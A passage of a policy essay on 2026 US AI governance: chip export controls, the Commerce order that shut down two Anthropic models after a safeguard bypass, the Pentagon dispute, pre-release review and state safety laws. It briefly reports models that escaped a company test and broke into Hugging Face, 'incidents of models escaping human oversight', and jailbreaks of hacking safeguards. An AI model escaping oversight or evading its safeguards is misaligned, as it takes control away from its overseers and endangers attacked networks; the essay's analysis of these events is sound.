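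The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 is a different kind of evidence because it measured a specific danger. The Chinese model succeeded in one of ten attempts at the simulated attack, well behind the best closed models. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if the attempts were independent and the true success rate were one in ten, seven tries would give a better than even chance of at least one success. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and early failures in a real network might alert the defenders. Still, the result suggests that a model well behind the frontier may already be capable enough to do harm.

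Chip controls can do little about that harm once the weights are public. They did not improve Kimi K3's safeguards, though they may have delayed the model by some months, which would have helped if defenders had used the time to patch their systems.

### Putting a price on a licence

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, including the H20, in return for export licences. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 there for a 25 percent share. The government has no obvious power to collect such a share directly, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 act forbids fees for licence applications. In the same week as the January 2026 rule, Trump imposed a 25 percent import tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips. H200s bound for China have to enter the United States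 for testing, so the tariff applies to them.

These payments are hard to justify by the reasons BIS gave in 2022. A quarter of the price would not compensate for an H200 that helped China design nuclear weapons, and the government has no security reason to charge for one that wouldn't. A defender could say that risk comes in degrees and that a charge reduces sales at the margin. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued instead, in July 2025, that selling China second-rank chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. That strategy is coherent and directly addresses the worry about Chinese self-reliance, but the charge works against it by making Chinese chips more competitive.

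Chip controls have also become part of trade negotiations with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the restriction on the H20 as a bargaining chip in talks with Beijing, and officials linked its removal to supplies of Chinese rare earths. The September 2025 rule that extended the trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies lasted six weeks before it was suspended from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Beijing suspended its own rare-earth rules in November 2025. In November 2026, Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too slowly against Megaspeed. Trump said he understood "both sides of it" and suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China (ABC News).

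Governments bargain over security, and arms control depends on it. An agreement in which China gave up a military use of AI in return for chips would be a security measure for both sides. Exchanging chips for minerals is different, because the danger named in the rule remains after the minerals arrive. Beijing also learns from such an exchange that a strong enough countermeasure can get a control lifted, which gives it a reason to devise new countermeasures.

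Through all these changes, the US has kept its ban on selling China the most advanced chips. As with China's ban on mineral sales to the American military, a government's refusal to trade something away is decent evidence that it considers the restriction necessary for its security. By that measure, the American case is fairly convincing for the most advanced chips but weak for the H20 and H200, where officials have changed the rule depending on what they could get in return.

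## The June 2026 US order against foreign access to two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to restrict who could use two finished AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Their developer, the American company Anthropic, switched both off for every customer worldwide. The department lifted the controls 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether it had the power to impose them.

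### From release to return

Anthropic released the models on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They are two versions of one underlying model, which the company says finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

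Within days the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers showing that users could partly bypass Fable 5's safeguards. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, relayed in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The officials decided to cut off access, and President Trump approved the decision soon afterwards.

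Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could access either model inside or outside the United States. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to comply and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow, but the company withdrew both models that day.

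Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable to customers until 1 July, the day after Lutnick ended the controls on both models. Anthropic was then still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad.

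### Why a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone

Lutnick's order depended on a user's nationality, which an internet company usually doesn't know. Anthropic could have blocked most connections from abroad, but that would not have excluded a Canadian engineer working in Chicago. The order also covered companies incorporated abroad. An American firm that had built Fable 5 into its product would have had to check its staff and customers too. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

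With more notice, Anthropic could have asked users for identity documents, as banks do. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the company has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. A future order might therefore block only foreigners, but all other users would have to prove their identity too.

That would make the order narrower but not better suited to the danger. As written, it left American criminals free to use Fable 5, and they lost access only because the order was hard to comply with. An analysis published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the episode a contested safety intervention through the wrong instrument. On this reading, the order singled out foreigners because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. That seems right, since a model whose safeguards fail is unsafe no matter who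 uses it.

### The dispute over the danger

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive* of 12 June that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. According to CyberScoop, officials concluded that if researchers in the United States could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) adds that officials were reportedly worried about Chinese access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company, which prohibits use of its products from within China. The Chinese operation that Anthropic reported in late 2025 suggests that such a prohibition does not stop a determined state.

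The significance of the bypass depends on how much it helped attackers. Anthropic compared Fable 5's results in the Amazon report with those of less capable models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software flaws. The report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, which every model Anthropic tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce. Anthropic had not mentioned this demonstration on 12 June, when it described only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities".

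A ban on foreign access to Fable 5 cannot keep from China something a Chinese model already does, so the comparison is strong evidence about the particular results in the report. It is weaker evidence about what a patient attacker might have achieved with the same bypass. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. It also says the US government, the British AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release without finding a "universal" bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful uses.

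Several outside specialists agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than the findings justified (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter that had more than 40 signatories by the Sunday after the order and nearly 150 by Tuesday. The signatories argued that other leading models had the same problem and that the shutdown hurt defenders more than attackers (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). Many of them want such tools for their own work, and they did not have to test the model to sign. Moussouris's opinion carries more weight because she had read the findings.

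The government gave its fullest public answer in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), testified before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that work belonged to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body.

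Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and a later version, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic benefits from the verdict it reports. The verdict does not directly contradict Kessler, because CAISI may have reached it after 12 June, and strong safeguards may still be too weak for a model with unusual hacking skill. But if CAISI did think highly of the original safeguards, the government needs another reason for treating the bypass as an emergency.

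Anthropic also argued that perfect safeguards are probably impossible at present, so a government that recalled a model over every narrow bypass would halt new releases by all frontier developers. This is a good objection to zero tolerance, but it also gives a government reason to worry, because a company that expects its safeguards to fail sometimes is relying on finding each failure before an attacker does.

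During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for dangerous material. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

### The letter and the two laws behind it

Lutnick's order was an is-informed letter, the same confidential tool that BIS used in 2025 to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip. When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. Kessler said an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval, and that this one had no interagency review.

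Such speed is useful when a suspicious shipment is about to leave a port. But no other department has to check the reasoning, and rival developers can't learn what would prompt a similar letter to them. The public could read this letter only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

One of the two authorities Lutnick cited was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In a letter on 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked him whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the same section requires before officials identify such a technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The act also requires officials to consider foreign progress in a technology, which makes the comparison with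 Kimi K2.7 legally relevant.

Lutnick's other authority was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations. It lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this finding some factual basis, but calls it unprecedented to impose a worldwide licence requirement on this ground. The order covered Canadians and Japanese as well as Russians, and Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses concerned him. Worldwide coverage could guard against a Chinese agent posing as a Canadian, but the agent could equally pose as an American, whom the order did not cover.

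### Is a model "technology"?

The 2018 act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something. Model weights fit that definition fairly well, and the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself".

Lutnick's letter, however, named the two models, not their weights. Mayer Brown believes this would be the first time the department had treated a model itself as controlled technology. Lutnick also did not identify any controlled product that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use. The regulatory definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and can hardly refer to systems like Fable 5.

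Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic might have relied on an exemption for software already widely available. The exemption doesn't fit very well. Millions of people could use Fable 5, but none received a copy, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic had published it.

### Is using a model an export?

The deemed-export rule applies only if someone releases technology or source code to a foreigner, but Fable 5's customers receive only answers to their questions.

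BIS's earlier statements support the view that this is not an export. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on BIS's 2009, 2011 and 2014 opinions about remote access, and that these were still on the BIS website in June. In 2016 BIS added that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The Remote Access Security Act, which was pending in Congress at the time of the order, would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled items. The bill would have little purpose if everyone agreed that BIS already had this power, though it does not prove that BIS lacked it, since legislators sometimes pass laws to remove doubt.

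The department's best reply is that access can gradually transfer some of a model's ability through distillation, in which a rival sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing ordinary software's source code from its object code. An expert can sometimes do this, slowly and imperfectly, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code.

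Rozenshtein has also raised the possibility that a single answer could count as technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. That would avoid the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's order covered both models in full, including their harmless answers.

The government's legal case is strongest for foreign employees who handle the model weights, because giving a foreign engineer access to them probably counts as a release. Yet Anthropic's foreign employees were among the first to regain access to Mythos 5, on 26 June, while the government continued to block ordinary customers from using Fable 5, even though its legal case for restricting them was much weaker.

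*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the legal authority for the order plausible and the facts murky, while the Harvard essay found the legal basis "novel and uncertain". The Harvard essay also considers whether the Treasury could have acted under sanctions law, which already covers some cloud services. The Treasury would have faced a different legal problem there, because sanctions law bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

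### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes the company's complaint, which called Fable 5 "integral to building and operating its platform". Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act, and that the model and its answers were protected informational materials.

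The company dropped the case once access returned. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question, so the Commerce Department can rely on the same legal theory again.

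Anthropic did not sue over the June order. HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may work better than litigation in such disputes, which is probably good advice for a company losing customers every day. It is less helpful to other companies, because they learn nothing about their rights from a private settlement.

Congress has not received full answers either. The four House members had asked whether officials had tested other models against the same standard and what criteria they would use to lift the controls. Kessler's testimony covered the lack of interagency review but gave no criteria for lifting the controls. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next laboratory to come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

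### The terms of the settlement

Lutnick ended the controls with another letter, which Reuters saw and DW summarises. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company did not keep its commitments.

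Anthropic published a more detailed list of four commitments:

1. Before it releases a model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give designated government partners early access to the model and its safeguards. Anthropic staff will work with the government's testers.
2. It will investigate significant bypasses and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government, and share new safeguards for independent testing. It will also send the government its reports on threats before publishing them.
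3. It will set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government tests.
4. It will work with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Most of these commitments resemble the duties that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act places on every developer of the most capable models. But they bind only Anthropic, which made them to officials who could shut off its products again.

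Anthropic had asked for a general rule. Two days before the order, Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. In its statement of 12 June, the company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it did so through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is surprising because Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed on 2 June, set up only a voluntary review before release.

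### A scale for safeguard failures

The dispute over Fable 5 was hard to settle partly because companies and governments had no agreed way to say how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It rates each failure by four criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond tools already available | Other models or tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
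| Breadth | How many kinds of target or attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work it takes to turn the bypass into an attack | Skilled prompting and many attempts | Success on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted researcher | Already public |

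In Anthropic's draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A bypass that scores zero on capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores would be. Otherwise, the four scores together give a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it.

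Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that led a model to reveal the flaw before any other tool could find it would have been serious. A bypass that produced the same answer today would score zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the Amazon finding would presumably be CJS-0 by this standard. The standard sensibly focuses on what an attacker gains. But it measures that gain against what is already on the market, so the release of one dangerous model would lower the score for similar failures in all the others. If several companies released equally dangerous models, a bypass of any one of them might be rated informational even though the total danger had grown. A regulator that adopted the scale would also need a fixed limit on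 the harm it would accept.

### The Pentagon's earlier designation

Many critics connected the June order with Anthropic's months-old dispute with the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

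Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could have grave consequences, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other suppliers had never raised these concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty for military operations if it reserves control over lawful uses.

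The Pentagon could have bought from another supplier, and Anthropic offered to help with the change. Instead, on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. The formal designation as a supply-chain risk followed on 3 March.

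The government relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to litigate in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the president's order, Hegseth's directive and one of the designations were unlawful. The government had given its reasons in a four-page memorandum. Its officials had backed away from the claim that Anthropic could secretly get into deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their remaining reason was that they didn't trust Anthropic, largely because of its public criticism. Lin found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair process.

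On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit court of appeals ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a case concerning the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work that the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The judges were reluctant to overrule the military. In April, they had cited an active armed conflict when they declined to suspend Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

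The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its own systems and excluding it from defence work, but Lin ruled against the broader boycott. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

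### Was the June order political?

It is reasonable to suspect that politics influenced the June order. Trump approved it less than four months after calling Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and a federal judge has since found that his administration had punished the company for its opinions. Lutnick gave no detailed evidence in his letter, and Anthropic's rivals sold models that could reproduce the results in the Amazon report. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that politics had played a part in the decision.

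Other facts suggest that officials were really alarmed about hacking. The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners in Glasswing. Officials lifted the controls within weeks, once Anthropic fixed the reported bypass, which would be odd if they mainly wanted to hurt the company. Lin noted that the government was discussing the use of Mythos in sensitive work even while it defended the Pentagon's designation in court. HSF Kramer cites reports that officials asked OpenAI in June to release its GPT-5.6 model first to a small group of approved organisations, so the government's concern was not limited to Anthropic.

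OpenAI received a request, though, while Anthropic received an order with the threat of prosecution. Timing explains part of the difference, because Fable 5 was already public and GPT-5.6 was not, but it doesn't explain why officials apparently gave Anthropic no chance to fix the problem first. The most likely explanation is that the government was alarmed by a real but modest finding and used its fastest legal tool, and that poor relations with Anthropic made it less willing to wait. The evidence that the government planned to punish the company is much weaker here than in the Pentagon case, where Lin could cite the officials' own words.

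Kessler says the government makes "independent assessments" of frontier models, which may well be true, but outsiders cannot check this in the present case. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's complaint that the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent standard for using it. If the Commerce Department had published a threshold and tested GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 against it as well as Anthropic's models, the company's critics and defenders could at least have argued about the results.

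## US pre-release review and the bills that would put it into law

Congress has never passed a safety law for frontier models, so the Commerce Department had no federal safety standard to apply when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. The White House had resisted strict rules since early 2025, arguing mainly that they would slow American companies and help China win a race for advanced AI. But in June 2026 the White House began reviewing some new models before release, under a procedure it has not published. Several members of Congress now want to replace that procedure with a statute.

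### The race argument since 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 placed few binding duties on companies. Its best-known rule required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report the training and their safety test results to the government. Trump promised during his campaign to repeal what he called a "dangerous" order that "hinders AI Innovation", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

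In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. The plan asked federal agencies to consider how strictly a state regulates AI before giving that state AI-related funding. It also asked CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, so government testing continued as a security task after the reporting duty ended.

State laws were harder to remove. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the House had passed in May. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, attributes the federal opposition to worry about overregulation and its "chilling effects."

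Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that the race argument depends on three conditions, and the events of 2026 allow a rough check of each. The first is that a lead lasts. In December the best American closed models were only about three months ahead of the best Chinese open-weight model, so the lack of federal rules did not produce a long lead. The second is that regulation slows developers. California's safety law has applied to frontier developers since January, and they have released a series of stronger models since then, which suggests that light duties do little to slow them, though heavier ones might. The third is that speed without safeguards makes a country safer, but the models that broke into Hugging Face in July escaped from an American company's own test.

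The best reply to Abiri is that limits on releasing American models could help Chinese rivals sell theirs abroad, as the risk-intelligence firm RANE warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Foreign buyers who switched to Chinese open-weight models would depend on products whose safeguards anyone can strip and which no American regulator can recall. Someone who cared only about safety could accept this argument. But a bank in Brazil is unlikely to switch suppliers over a two-week delay. It is more likely to switch if it cannot tell whether the delay will last two weeks or a year, so the risk of losing customers is a better argument for published rules with deadlines than for having no rules.

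### How Executive Order 14409 works

Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking changed the discussion in Washington. By late May the White House was ready to sign an order on frontier models and had invited leading AI executives to the ceremony, but it abruptly postponed the signing (Lennett 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). An earlier draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The order Trump signed on 2 June shortened the review period to 30 days.

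The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It then sets out a procedure:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified process for measuring how good a model is at hacking and defence, and a threshold for concern.
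2. The director of the NSA decides whether a model crosses the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting several other officials.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development is covered.
4. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

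The order covers only cyber abilities. It would not cover a model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous biological virus but was mediocre at hacking. The 30-day limit applies only to the government's first look at the model. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before the public does.

The choice of the NSA is unusual. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The NSA has the expertise because it protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, but that work also makes it a likely user of the ability it is judging. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects agencies to examine models for offensive as well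 as defensive uses. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The order requires confidentiality protections and limits on use but does not provide for an outsider to check them.

The same Congressional researchers list the weaknesses of a voluntary scheme. A major developer may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the danger. A government store of sensitive details about every frontier model would also attract spies. The order provides no new money for this work.

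The order does not name CAISI, which has done much of the testing, and gives its parent body, NIST, only a consulting role. NIST already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major models before and after release, but these did not cover other frontier developers or require NIST to publish results. Congress has never written CAISI into law, so a commerce secretary could change its job or close it. A House draft from June 2026 would give it a statutory basis, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

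### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of "voluntary"

The review is formally voluntary. Section 3(c) of the order bars officials from reading it as authority for a mandatory licence, and the order sets no penalty for a company that stays out. It also creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer has no appeal against the NSA's decision. Just Security noted that the administration would have needed an existing or new statute to create a licensing system, and expected judges to block any attempt without plausible legal backing. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used an existing export control statute against Anthropic. The legal backing was plausible enough that the company complied at once, and no judge ruled on it.

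OpenAI had planned an open launch of its next models, the GPT-5.6 family, for 26 June, but the government asked it to begin with a small group. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 20 partners received access and that the government approved each by name. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). CAISI ran additional tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. The Commerce Department then cleared a wide release. Quartz (2026) reports that the public rollout of the flagship model began on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one.

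OpenAI complied because it considered this the best way to reach wider availability. But it publicly argued that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, including those who defend networks.

OpenAI could have refused the delay without breaking any law, but the department asking for it had just forced a rival's models off the market, and Anthropic's were still partly restricted. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, concludes that the government now in effect runs a licensing system. The center is a left-leaning think tank and a constant critic of Trump, but Conner's description fits what happened to OpenAI. He also accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have imposed them. He objects to the lack of a statute and of public rules.

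Officials reviewed GPT-5.6 before the framework for such reviews existed, since they had until 1 August to design it. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding what to approve, PYMNTS reports. He blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so had neither hired experts nor prepared. Testing a model that might be very good at hacking is still worth a 13-day delay, but a developer that knew the tests in advance could have planned for it.

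### An unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was finished, but it would not disclose the contents, who had read them or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still unpublished in September, as did Conner (2026) in October in *The Many Open Questions*, written for the legal publication Lawfare. Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing a model with a foreign government. The second matters to Britain, whose institute depends on developers to grant access.

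There are good reasons to classify the test tasks. A developer could train a model to do badly on tasks it knew about, and an attacker could learn which skills worry the NSA most. The case for hiding the procedure is much weaker, because publishing how long a review may take, who decides and how a company can object would not help hackers.

Secrecy also makes abuse hard to rule out. Conner imagines an administration that gives the Republican Party, but not the Democrats, early access to a model before an election. Nobody has shown that officials chose any of OpenAI's partners for political reasons, but the public cannot check the list. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, raises a similar concern from the right. It argues that a government that can hold up a laboratory's revenue can extract concessions, and that officials who now ask about hacking could later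 make demands about speech. It compares this with Beijing's veto over AI products, and China's filing system shows that a pre-release test can cover a model's political answers.

### External auditors by 31 December

The White House added a second voluntary scheme on 29 September, when Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on safety controls, independent audits and stopping models from getting into systems they should not enter (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Trump also planned a ten-person oversight board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

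Six companies signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. A White House task force oversees it. The task force is called the Super Intelligence (SI) Force because Trump has told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the SI Force adopted its charter in mid-October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, so intelligence officials lead both federal schemes.

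The White House published the accord's first deadlines on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

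The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before they have to finish the standards for the auditors to check, and they will write those standards themselves. The accord sets no date for the end of an audit. An auditor with access to a laboratory may still find problems that the company has missed or played down, but a company can choose a lenient auditor and an easy standard without breaking the accord.

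Two weeks before the signing, a coalition that includes Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies had asked Senate leaders for stronger measures. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition called for binding government standards, mandatory, independent audits, and a guarantee that states could go further than Congress. It relied mostly on recent evidence, citing whistleblowers and that summer's incidents of models escaping human oversight.

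### What California and New York require

California passed the first American law on frontier AI safety in September 2025. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with stricter duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and release a report with each new frontier model. The law also protects employees who warn of serious danger.

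A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls counts without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI probably did not have to report the Hugging Face intrusion under this definition, but probably did under the EU's. A definition centred on casualties leaves out near misses, from which aviation regulators learn a great deal.

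New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report. It creates an office in the state's financial regulator to receive the reports and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois legislature passed a third frontier bill, SB 315, shortly before the June federal draft, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

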